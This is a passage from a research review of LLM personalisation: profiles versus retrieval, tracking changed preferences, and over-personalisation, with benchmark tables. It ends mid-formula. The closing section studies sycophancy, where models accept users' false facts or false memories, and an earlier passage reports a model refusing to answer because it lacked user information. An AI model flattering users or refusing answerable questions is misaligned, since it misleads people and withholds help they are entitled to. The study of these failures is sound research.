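An older experiment on LaMP suggests one reason why past questions add so little. In *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization of Large Language Models*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) first tested whether records help because they resemble the current task or because they come from the same user. They gave a small model one record at a time. A similar record from another person improved results on two of six tasks and worsened them on four. A random record from the user was better on most tasks, and a similar record from the user was best on nearly all. ENOUGH's matched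 replacements suggest that other people's records can be more useful than this when software chooses them carefully.

Wu and colleagues then split each record into its input, such as an article, and the user's response, such as the headline they wrote. They combined inputs from one set of records with responses from another. The user's own headlines helped even when paired with the wrong articles, while choosing better articles made little difference. The exception was product ratings, where the stars are of little use without the reviews.

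Dropping the inputs also left room for more responses in a 512-token prompt, which raised the F-score on film tags from 0.571 to 0.626 and ROUGE-1 on headlines from 0.182 to 0.188. Putting the most relevant records first instead of last had a similarly modest effect, raising ROUGE-1 on headlines from 0.152 to 0.161.

These experiments used a 250-million-parameter model, with some checks on a 7-billion-parameter one. On LaMP's writing tasks, the user's past responses are also direct examples of what the model has to produce, so it isn't surprising that they matter most.

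The histories in LaMP-QA contain the questions people asked but none of the answers they liked. A model can therefore learn that a user worries about his knee, but not whether he prefers a weekly plan or a short list of warnings. Adding the answers each user accepted would show whether they help a model answer new questions as much as past headlines help it write new ones.

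## Which works better, profile prompting or retrieval?

Profiles have worked better than retrieved records in most direct comparisons, usually by a small margin. Profiles did better in both PersonaFeedback and CoPA, though the scoring gave them an advantage. Three benchmarks from 2026 score the results differently and cover different tasks: explaining medical research, helping someone in distress and choosing a product.

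### Health summaries for lay readers

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied plain-language summaries of medical research. They surveyed 50 US adults without medical training about their education, health literacy, interests and familiarity with various diseases. Each person then read six research abstracts. For three, they marked the terms they wanted the summary to define or illustrate. For the other three, they asked a chatbot questions. The researchers later had five models summarise the abstracts without seeing these requests, and checked how many of the requests each summary met.

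For profile prompting, the models received the survey answers, either as structured attributes or as a first-person narrative that GPT-5.2 had written from them. For retrieval, they received the reader's most similar earlier abstract and what the reader had asked about it, or the equivalent from a similar reader. The table gives GPT-5.2's scores on scales from 0 to 1.

| Information given to GPT-5.2 | Requested explanations supplied | Questions answered | Factuality |
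|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.329 | 0.425 | 0.642 |
| Structured profile | 0.554 | 0.564 | 0.509 |
| Narrative profile | 0.525 | 0.557 | 0.488 |
| Reader's own earlier abstract | 0.505 | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| Similar reader's abstract | 0.505 | 0.522 | 0.533 |

All five models supplied more of the requested explanations when given the structured profile than when given the reader's own earlier abstract, though on Mistral 7B the gap was only 0.005. On GPT-5.2 it was 0.049, much smaller than retrieval's gain of 0.176 over no information. Some of both gains may not come from personalisation. Telling a model that the reader has no medical training could prompt it to define more terms, which would help almost any lay reader. Chan and colleagues didn't test mismatched profiles, so the size of this effect is unknown.

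Retrieval also had very little data to search. Each reader had at most five other abstracts, and the collection covered 12 health topics, so the closest match might concern a different disease. A reader's questions about kidney inflammation are little help in predicting what they need explained in a study of depression. The similar-reader condition didn't test retrieval alone, because its prompts also contained the reader's own profile. Adding another person's record to that profile lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.554 to 0.505.

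Personalisation made the summaries less reliable. An LLM judge scored factuality by comparing each explanation that went beyond the abstract with five passages from the medical literature. Personalisation lowered this score in all 30 combinations of method and model. The structured profile lowered it more than the reader's own earlier abstract did on all five models. A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false, since the five passages may not cover it. But the judge agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 sampled claims.

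Chan and colleagues also had the judge check the summaries for biased framing of protected groups. With Qwen3-4B, it flagged 6.5% of the summaries based on narrative profiles and none of those based on structured profiles. With either type of profile, it flagged 1.5% or fewer for Mistral 7B and MedGemma, and none for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. However, the judge is less dependable at detecting such bias, as it agreed with most annotators on only 60% of the summaries they checked.

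In a separate part of the study, readers took comprehension tests. They first read three summaries written by experts, then discussed three other abstracts with the chatbot. GPT-5.2 used each abstract and the conversation about it to write a personalised summary. Average comprehension was 9.83 out of 12 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the experts', a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). But everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice may have helped. The personalised summaries were also shorter, and readers had already been able to ask questions. This part of the study doesn't compare profiles with retrieval, and it can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of the conversation.

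Readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, including how well they explained unfamiliar ideas. But these ratings were almost uncorrelated with comprehension, with all correlations between -0.08 and 0.08. In one conversation about health programmes in nurseries, the chatbot described what such programmes often include. The reader then chose answers that contradicted the research, which had found little or no effect on children's diet or activity.

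### Preferences that don't resemble the evidence

VIBE-BENCH is harder for retrieval by design. In its first task, a model reads a user's past conversations and responds to a distressing event with whichever of eight coping strategies suits the user's personality. In the second, it works out the user's occupation from their descriptions of their work, then judges whether the job matches their leisure interests. These are the averages that Jiang and colleagues report for six models:

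| Information given to the model | Coping strategy (% correct) | Job and interests (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 50.0 |
| Full history | 18.4 | 60.8 |
| Summarised profile | 24.2 | 62.2 |
| Records with shared words (BM25) | 21.5 | 55.5 |
| Records with similar meaning | 22.7 | 55.7 |

On the second task, where guessing scores 50%, the profile beat retrieval by more than six points on average and did better on five of the six models. On the first task, it led by only 1.5 points, or about two of the 128 test questions, and retrieval by meaning did as well or better on three of the models.

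Suppose Maya writes that a close friend has stopped speaking to her. The useful evidence might be a conversation about her job in which she described making a checklist for every delivery. This suggests that she is conscientious, and the benchmark links conscientiousness with problem-solving. A search for messages about friendship would rank that conversation low, but a model writing a profile reads all the conversations before it knows the question, so it can record her job and habits. Jiang and colleagues inspected the summaries and found that many mentioned the user's occupation, which the second task depends on.

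However, finding the evidence was the smaller difficulty. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on versions of the benchmark that stated different amounts of the reasoning. When the user's history stated the preferred strategy, both models were always right. In the original version, they were right about 18% of the time on the first task. Stating the user's personality trait, so the models didn't have to infer it, raised this only to 21–22%. The models mostly failed to connect the trait with a strategy, which even perfect retrieval wouldn't fix. Training models on worked examples that explained the connection raised accuracy by a reported 44% on the first task and 8% on the second.

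The low scores may also reflect how the benchmark defines a correct answer. For users high in neuroticism, the only accepted strategies are avoiding the problem and suppressing thoughts about it. These may be what such users tend to do rather than what would help them. A model that suggested talking to a friend would be marked wrong, though many users might prefer its answer.

### Predicting what someone will buy

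*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,648 real shopping sessions from a video platform that also sells products. Each user began with a vague search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), refined it, viewed about 14 products and bought one. The model is given a search, the candidate products and the user's earlier activity, and must predict which product the user bought.

User history helped only slightly. With the vague search, GPT-5.2 ranked the purchased item first 23.8% of the time without history and 25.6% with 60 past records. With the user's later, more specific search, the same records raised its accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4%.

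Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models were struggling to extract preferences from the raw records. They had GPT-5.2 read the search and the history and write a list of preferences, which replaced the history in the prompt. On 500 vague searches, the purchased item came first this often:

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.4% |
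| Extracted preferences | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

The gains for the two weaker models amount to between six and ten sessions. GPT-5.2 gained nothing, perhaps because it could already extract the preferences while answering. The experiment differs from an ordinary comparison of profiles and retrieval, because the list of preferences was specific to the search and the raw history was itself a selection of up to 60 records. The results suggest that once the evidence is in the prompt, rewriting it as preferences makes little difference.

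The histories did contain information specific to each user. In another test, the model chose between the purchased item and one other product the user had viewed. Yang and colleagues compared the user's real history with a counterfactual one, a history of the same length from someone else:

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 68.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
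| Search and another user's history | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Search and the user's own history | 79.3% | 83.1% | 79.5% |

This is better evidence of personalisation than LaMP-QA's random histories provide, because the user's own history raised the score by 10 to 12 points compared with no history. The other users weren't matched for taste, though, so a similar shopper's history might have helped too.

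Shuffled histories also lowered accuracy on the full ranking task, from 24.2% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 22.7% to 20.5% for Qwen3. Both models did slightly worse with 240 records than with 60. So the models could use a history to compare two products, but gained much less from it when they had to rank 14. On 100 vague searches, human judges picked the purchased item 34% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. Neither could be expected to get close to 100%, because purchases also depend on stock and on what the platform displayed.

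### Combining a summary with retrieved records

*Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (Richardson, Kar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method that combined profile prompting with retrieval and was meant to be fast enough for voice assistants. The answering model could read only 512 tokens, which left room for about four past records. A larger model wrote a summary of each user in advance, so the assistant only had to add one retrieved record when the user asked something.

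These are their results on LaMP, with a small model fine-tuned for each task:

| Task | Four records | Summary only | Summary and one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (% correct) | 70.9 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| News categories (% correct) | 80.7 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Product ratings (average error in stars) | 0.280 | 0.305 | 0.277 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.188 | 0.170 | 0.181 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.448 |
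| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.512 |

A summary and one record did about as well as four records on five of the six tasks, and significantly better on citations and news categories. For news categories, the summary only gave the category the journalist wrote in most often across their whole history, which four records can't reliably reveal. For paper titles, the summary alone gave no improvement over an unpersonalised model, while a single record without a summary scored 0.447. An example of the author's wording evidently mattered more than a description of it. The combination worked because the two parts supplied different kinds of information.

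Richardson and colleagues also suggested that a summary could help new users if it drew on the users' descriptions of themselves or on data from other applications, but they didn't test this.

Their method has since become a standard point of comparison. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, a "profile" did much better than plain retrieval on LaMP's classification tasks, but that profile combined a summary with retrieved records. The result therefore supports adding a summary to retrieval, but doesn't show that a summary can replace retrieval.

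Results were less encouraging on a harder task. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) used Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. From about 48 candidate replies, the model had to pick the one that changed the original poster's mind. The scores below average four measures of ranking quality, and higher is better.

| Information given to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
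|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Most recent records | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| Most similar records | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Summary | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| Most similar records and a summary | 26.0 | 26.2 |

The summary beat similar records on both models, but Qwen did best with no user information. Adding a summary to similar records helped by half a point or less, and adding one to recent records didn't help. These small gaps are weak evidence because the test had only 133 posts. Adapters trained on each user's history and the task did better, at 31.2 and 30.2.

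### Using the profile to guide the search

Newer methods connect the two parts more closely. In PPRO, a memory system that Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User-Aware Recall*, describe, the profile goes into the prompt and also influences which records the search retrieves. Apart from a small bonus for matching features such as tense, a record d gets the score

score(d) = λ × sim(x, d) + (1 − λ) × sim(profile, d)

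where x is a rewritten version of the question, sim is the similarity between two embeddings, and λ sets the balance between question and profile. Suppose Tom's profile mentions his knee operation and blood pressure, and he asks how to start running. With invented similarities to the profile, his records score as follows:

| Record | Similarity to question | Similarity to profile | Score at λ = 0.3 |
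|---|---|---|---|
| How do I start running after years without exercise? | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| I haven't exercised for years. Can I start running? | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Which exercise lowers blood pressure? | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Is it normal for my knee to swell after walking to the shops? | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| How should a client depreciate a van? | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The knee record moves from fourth place to first, which is what Tom needs. But the profile favours the same records whatever he asks. If he asked about tax, the van record might have a similarity of 0.80 to his question and the knee record 0.05. At λ = 0.3, the knee record would still score higher, at 0.58 to 0.45. A higher λ would prevent this, but would also raise the knee record less when he asks about running.

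On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, PPRO scored 48.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, using GPT-4o and an untrained query rewriter. The next best memory system scored 40.9, and putting the full conversation in the prompt scored 29.5. PPRO also stores memories differently from the other systems, so its whole lead can't be attributed to the profile. LoCoMo tests recall of facts, which is only part of personalising an answer.

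Another approach uses retrieval to build the profile. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* describes a system for predicting which arguments will persuade someone. A model writes search queries for what the system still needs to know about the user, then summarises the records it finds. These queries retrieved more useful records than a search with the original post. The researchers concluded that the search program was adequate but the post was an incomplete query. For Tom, such a query might be "injuries or medical advice about exercise", which would find the knee question much more easily than "How should I start running?"

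*PersonaAgent* (2025) keeps both dated records of events for retrieval and a compact profile of lasting traits drawn from those records.

### When to use each approach

**Length of history** matters because a short history may need neither method. Five past conversations can go into the prompt whole, and Ju and colleagues found 15 raw items more useful than a summary of them on both writing tasks. With a longer history, a summary has to leave out more, and a search has more useful records to find but also more distracting ones to return. The benchmarks above didn't test both methods at several lengths, so it isn't clear at what length one starts to work better than the other.

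There is better support for choosing between them by how closely the evidence about the user resembles the question. Retrieval suits a question on a subject the user has discussed before, such as a follow-up about lentil soup. A profile works better when the evidence is spread across unrelated conversations, as in VIBE-BENCH, or when the useful fact is a pattern, such as the category a journalist usually writes in.

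Sometimes the current conversation already contains what the model needs. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that couldn't see the user's profile preferred the answer written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. Showing the evaluator the true profile reduced this only to 54.8%. In the benchmark, personalisation was most useful when the right answer depended on the user and the conversation hadn't yet revealed much about them. Most models also wrote shorter answers when given a profile, and those that shortened them most tended to do worst, so length may explain part of the result.

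The original records work better than a profile for questions about **exact details**. If Tom asks which painkiller his surgeon told him to avoid, a profile that says only "recovering from knee surgery" doesn't contain the answer. On LoCoMo's questions about single facts, the full conversation scored 61.6 and PPRO 45.7, although PPRO scored much higher on questions about time. Smaller models may depend more on the original text. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025), a study of simulated household robots, found that summarising past interactions barely affected two large models but reduced the success of two small ones. The summaries had removed the sequences of actions that the small models were using as examples.

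Retrieval might miss a detail that the model needs to answer safely. Tom's knee problem probably belongs in a short profile that is always in the prompt, and retrieval can add the specifics when he asks about exercise.

**Cost** depends on how often the profile changes. A 300-token profile adds 618 fewer tokens per question than the five records that Liu and colleagues retrieved for each LaMP question, which added 918. But writing the profile also costs money, and *ProTTT* (2026), which presents a way of storing a user's history in an adapter, notes that a profile needs revising as the history grows. If the summariser reads a 50,000-token history for each revision, it takes about 81 questions to save as many tokens as it read. Someone who asks three questions a day would need nearly four weeks. Updating the old summary with only the latest conversation costs much less but carries old mistakes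 forward, such as Tom's gluten-free diet.

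## Do models keep following preferences as conversations grow and tastes change?

Suppose Maya tells an assistant in January that she has gone vegetarian. If it suggests chicken curry 50 messages later, it has failed to follow a preference that still holds. If she goes back to eating meat in June and it is still suggesting lentils in September, it is applying a preference she has dropped. The assistant has to keep using old information but also recognise when to stop, so fixing one failure can make the other worse.

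### Preferences stated many messages ago

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still follow a preference after a long gap. Their benchmark, PrefEval, pairs each of 1,000 preferences with a question that a generic answer would probably get wrong. For example, a user who dislikes jazz later asks what to do in New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms: the user states it outright, reveals it by accepting or rejecting suggestions, or mentions it in passing. The researchers separated the preference from the question with up to 100,000 tokens of other people's unrelated chatbot conversations.

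An LLM judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, checked whether each answer was helpful and whether it violated the preference, acknowledged it or invented a different one. An answer passed if it was helpful and didn't violate the preference. The other two checks helped explain failures, for instance by separating answers that ignored the preference from those that acknowledged it and then violated it. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 200 of the judge's evaluations and found errors in 5%.

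Six models from 2024 started at about 80% accuracy on preferences stated outright, but dropped below 30% once five turns (each a message and its reply) separated the preference from the question. Beyond 30 turns, accuracy was close to zero.

Forgetting explains only part of this. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's earlier preferences, without saying what they were. These are the results for three stronger models on restaurant questions:

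| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After 10 turns, Gemini did not apply the preference unprompted but did when reminded, so it could clearly still find it. After 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, probably because they could no longer find the preference. The reminder still worked for o1-preview, the only one of the three models that reasons at length before answering.

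### What reminders, self-critique and retrieval recover

Zhao and colleagues compared the reminder with three other remedies. In the first, self-critique, the model drafts an answer, checks whether it followed the user's preference, and revises it. The second gives the model worked examples of reasoning about preferences. The third, retrieval, adds the five past exchanges most similar to the question. The table gives the results for one of the Claude 3 models on a multiple-choice version of the test, where random guessing scores 25%.

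| Method | 3,000 tokens | 84,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74% | 53% |
| Reminder | 96% | 82% |
| Self-critique | 77% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 90% | 75% |
| Retrieval | 97% | 81% |

Self-critique made the model much worse in the long conversation. When models couldn't find the preference, they tended to invent one while revising and switch to a different option at random. On written answers, retrieval was the best method for most models, and the reminder was the best prompting method. But both had side effects. Some answers acknowledged the right preference and then contradicted it, and with the prompting methods Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer, saying it lacked information about the user.

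PrefEval is also an easy test for retrieval. The inserted conversations have nothing to do with the user's question, so a preference needs to resemble the question only slightly to rank in the top five results. A real history would contain many other messages about food or travel.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a similar test with 100 simulated users and ran it on models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Performance fell significantly as conversations grew longer and as users expressed their preferences less directly. They also found that multiple-choice scores can overstate how well a model follows preferences. If a user dislikes something and three of the four options contain it, a model can pick the odd one out without using the preference.

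### PersonaMem: recalling a change and acting on it

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, which tests models on preferences that change. It has 20 simulated users, each with a timeline of events that alter their tastes. One user likes pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy and starts looking for gluten-free food. The researchers turned the timelines into histories of 10, 20 or 60 conversations, the longest running to about a million tokens. At different points the user asks something, and the model has to choose the best of four replies. The wrong replies rely on outdated or irrelevant information.

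There are seven types of question. These are the average scores of 15 models on histories of about 128,000 tokens:

| What the reply has to do | Correct |
|---|---|
| Recall why a preference changed | 72% |
| Trace how a preference changed over time | 62% |
| Recall a fact the user shared | 46% |
| Recognise the latest preference | 43% |
| Recommend something that fits current preferences | 43% |
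| Apply the reason for a preference to a new situation | 36% |
| Suggest something the user hasn't tried | 18% |

The paper summarises this as 60–70% for recalling facts and tracking changes, against 30–50% for using the latest information in a reply. The averages suggest a narrower conclusion. Models were clearly better at describing a change than at acting on it, but they were hardly better at recalling plain facts than at recognising the latest preference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that going through a user's changes in order makes a model reason about them, which it may not do when the user asks for a restaurant recommendation.

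The best models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 52% overall. Retrieving the five most relevant messages improved the results of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the only models tested with it. It helped most with recalling facts and handling new situations, and less with explaining why a preference had changed. It also did better than Mem0, a memory system that retrieves facts extracted from conversations. The researchers tested both methods only on the shortest histories, of about 32,000 tokens. Longer histories contain more outdated messages that a search could return.

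### One change of diet, three kinds of memory

Suppose Maya asks on 5 September, "What should I cook this week?" Her history contains these messages, with invented similarities to the question:

| Date | Message | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | I've gone vegetarian. What should I cook this week? | 0.92 |
| 2 March | Which vegetarian dinners are quick to cook? | 0.78 |
| 20 June | I'm eating meat again. How long do chicken thighs take? | 0.55 |
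| 14 August | How do I stop my shins hurting after a run? | 0.12 |

Here is what three systems would supply if she asked the question in April and again in September:

| System | April | September |
|---|---|---|
| Static profile, written in March | "Vegetarian" | "Vegetarian" |
| Similarity search, two results | The January and March messages | The January and March messages |
| Dated memory | "Vegetarian since 10 January" | "Eats meat since 20 June; vegetarian before that" |

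All three are right in April, but only the dated memory is right in September. The static profile is wrong because nobody has updated it. The search ranks the June message third because the outdated messages are more similar to the question. Returning three messages would include it, but the model would then have to work out which one is current, so the software should also supply the dates. Ranking by date instead of similarity would return the June message, but it would also return what Maya said about her shins, and a nut allergy she mentioned two years ago would eventually rank too low to be returned.

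*VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that carry out tasks, includes a simulated user whose tastes change in a similar way. A model kept rewriting a memory of the user's preferences, removing spicy food and pork when the user dropped them and adding Cantonese food. Over the user's 20 tasks, the average reward was 0.18 higher with this memory than with retrieval.

Developers disagree about whether to keep the old entry. In an example from *Agentic Memory* (2026), a student changes their preferred study session from 60 to 120 minutes. The agent updates the entry and later, once the student has settled on 120, removes any mention of 60. *PACMI* (2026) argues for keeping outdated memories as historical records but no longer using them to guide decisions. That would help if Maya asked for the lentil recipe she liked in spring.

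Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, give each memory four parts: a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and a status. The status is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. Maya's September memory might read:

> Vegetarian | said so on 10 January | all meals | superseded 20 June
>
> Eats meat | said so on 20 June | all meals | active

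Recording where a claim applies also guards against mistakes like the gluten-free diet in Tom's profile.

A model can still give the wrong answer even when the user states every change. In an example from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user switches their favourite music from folk to classical and, more than 20 turns later, sets their meal style to pescatarian. When the user then asks for their current music genre, the model replies "pescatarian".

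### PersonaMem-v2: a compact memory against the full history

Most users never state their preferences as clearly as Maya does. In Jiang, Yuan and colleagues' *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), 1,000 simulated users reveal most of theirs while asking for something else, such as help polishing an email that mentions what they eat. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, mostly scored between 37% and 48%, and cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference. Interpreting the evidence therefore seems harder than finding it. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 40.1% for stable preferences and 35.4% for changing ones, though the results for changing preferences varied widely. Accuracy was only 17.5% when the model had to tell someone else's preference from the user's own.

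Jiang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to keep a written memory. The software splits the history into chunks of up to 5,000 tokens. For each chunk Cᵢ, the model M reads the chunk and the existing memory and writes a new one:

mᵢ = M(Cᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

The memory can't exceed 2,048 tokens. After the last chunk, the model answers the question x from the memory alone:

y = M(x, m_T)

where m_T is the final memory. The model doesn't know the question while it is writing, so it has to predict what will matter. Training rewards it when the final answer fits the user, which makes the updates that led to that answer more likely. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to answer from the full history.

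| Model and information | Multiple choice | Written answers | History or memory tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, full history | 45.6% | 46.2% | 32,000 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, full history | 53.8% | 56.0% | 32,000 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, memory | 55.2% | 60.7% | 2,000 |

The memory did slightly better than the full history with a sixteenth of the tokens. Its lead of 1.4 points on multiple choice could be chance, even with 5,000 questions, but its lead of 4.7 points on written answers is less likely to be. The comparison with GPT-5-Chat is less fair, because that model wasn't trained for the task. GPT-5-Chat also graded the written answers in both training and testing, so the small model may have learned to produce answers that GPT-5-Chat scores highly.

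To write the memory in eight updates, the model reads the 32,000-token history once and the previous memory seven times, which comes to about 46,000 tokens. Each question then takes 30,000 fewer tokens, so the memory reduces the total by the second question, not counting the text the model writes.

Lu and colleagues ran PersonaMem-v2 again in November 2026 with two much larger models, which they didn't train. The full history now did best on multiple choice. With Qwen3.5-397B, accuracy was 56.9% with the full history, 53.7% with HabitusMem, 48.4% with a summary, 46.0% with retrieval and 44.6% with no history. The order was the same with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On written answers, however, Qwen scored 0.326 with HabitusMem and 0.227 with the full history, below the 0.256 it scored with no history. Lu and colleagues think the answer options help a model recognise the relevant preference in a long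 history. Users don't normally provide answer options, so the result for written answers is the better guide to ordinary use.

The labels for evidence, scope and status contributed only part of this. Removing them lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 1.3 points with Qwen and 1.9 with DeepSeek. Hiding the user's question from the program that writes the memory lowered accuracy far more, from 53.7% to about 40% with Qwen.

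### Changes the user never announces

Maya might never say that she's eating meat again. She might only ask how long to roast chicken thighs, and they could be for her parents. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The researchers ask about each change in three ways:

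- **Directly:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **With a false assumption:** since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Indirectly:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The best system in the main comparison, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right. Models often accepted the false assumption, and often found the new information but did not act on it.

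HorizonBench, from Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), includes the user's outdated preference as one of five answers. In one case, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers were the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong answers. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average, so change accounts for a small part of the difficulty. Scores are also low by design, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history.

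They tested two of the newest models on 200 questions about changed preferences:

| Information given | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so both models were failing to infer the change from the evidence, not just failing to find it. The inference is debatable in some cases, since a chief executive could still enjoy Socratic discussion. But when three people saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority chose the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases.

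On changed preferences, retrieval with BM25 lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score to 42.2%, from 52.1% with the full history. BM25 found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than a random selection of the same size would have. As in VIBE-BENCH, the useful evidence is about a different subject from the question.

Results are better for interests that expire, such as planning a cruise. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built user histories from anonymised social media activity and checked whether answers still relied on such interests. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% with a text memory it had updated itself, 73.1% with the full history and 56.9% with Mem0. It used the outdated interest in 25.7% of answers with the text memory and 51.4% with Mem0. The text memory used about 4,600 tokens per question, compared with 413,000 for the full history.

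That memory was poor at exact details. When users asked for a particular item they only vaguely remembered, GPT-5.5 scored 6.2% with the memory and 48.8% with the full history. Repeatedly rewriting the memory also loses information. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 63% of the facts that had entered the memory remained at the end, compared with 83% at 4,096 tokens and 91% at 8,192.

### How often should a profile change?

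Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this may come from people using the scale inconsistently. Even so, everyday tastes appear less stable than views on the general statements about AI behaviour that most PRISM-X participants still agreed with after two years.

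A profile therefore needs checking after a major event, even if the user hasn't mentioned a new preference. Having a model do this alone may not be enough. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 to take notes on the relevant conversations and record changed preferences, both scored lower than when they read the conversations directly. A single sentence stating the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, so having the assistant ask Maya whether she is still vegetarian would probably be more reliable.

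## When do models use a profile where it does not belong?

Suppose Maya's profile records, correctly, that she likes hiking, and she asks how to fill in her first tax return. Hiking has no bearing on the answer, so an assistant that brings it in is over-personalising, which means using information about her where it is irrelevant, repetitive or harmful. This can take four forms:

- **Irrelevant mention:** the answer compares the tax return to a mountain trail, with a base camp and a summit.
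- **Repetition:** her next questions, about a pension and a phone contract, get trail comparisons too.
- **Narrowing:** she asks what to do with her tax refund, and the answer suggests boots, a tent and a weekend in the hills but not paying off her credit card.
- **Deference, or sycophancy:** she thinks the boots are a work expense because she gets her best ideas on walks, and the model agrees.

All four resemble overfitting. The profile holds a few facts from a few situations, and the model applies them to every other situation. Maya's profile is accurate, but the model misjudges when each fact applies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts memories into those a person would ignore, might consider or would always consider when asking a particular question. Someone who likes Sichuan food would ignore that preference when checking the weather but might consider it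 when ordering dinner. A vegetarian would always consider being vegetarian when ordering dinner.

### OP-Bench: the same models with and without memory

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures irrelevant mention, repetition and sycophancy with 1,700 test items built around 20 users from LoCoMo's long conversations. In 318 items, the question is unrelated to the user's interests, such as a keen cook asking how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Another 100 are baiting questions, which only seem related, such as a basketball player asking how a friend can recover from a muscle pulled while jogging. Repetition is tested by 882 items. The remaining 400 test for sycophancy, checking whether the model accepts a false fact, an extreme value judgement or a false memory, such as a period of study in Germany that the user never mentioned.

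Six models answered each question without memory, with plain retrieval and with three memory systems: Mem0, MemU and MemOS. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for irrelevance and sycophancy. These are the averages of the six models' published scores, where 100 means no over-personalisation:

| Test | No memory | Plain retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 100 | 67 | 35 | 28 | 29 |
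| Baiting question | 98 | 49 | 33 | 28 | 26 |
| Repetition | 66 | 50 | 53 | 52 | 47 |
| False fact | 89 | 54 | 53 | 49 | 52 |
| Extreme value judgement | 89 | 59 | 59 | 55 | 58 |
| False memory | 39 | 22 | 19 | 18 | 19 |

Hu and colleagues report that memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and the system. Some of their printed averages don't match the scores being averaged, and recalculating every average with equal weight on the three categories gives drops of about 32% to 54%. Plain retrieval lowered scores the least on all six models by either calculation.

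Almost all of retrieval's advantage was on the unrelated and baiting questions. Retrieval also recalled less than MemU and MemOS did. On LoCoMo's own questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 49% with plain retrieval, 57% with MemU and 78% with MemOS. But a system that supplies less useful information doesn't necessarily over-personalise less. Mem0 scored only 6% on the same questions and still over-personalised more than retrieval did.

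The repetition score measures how different a user's answers are from one another:

S = 1 − s̄

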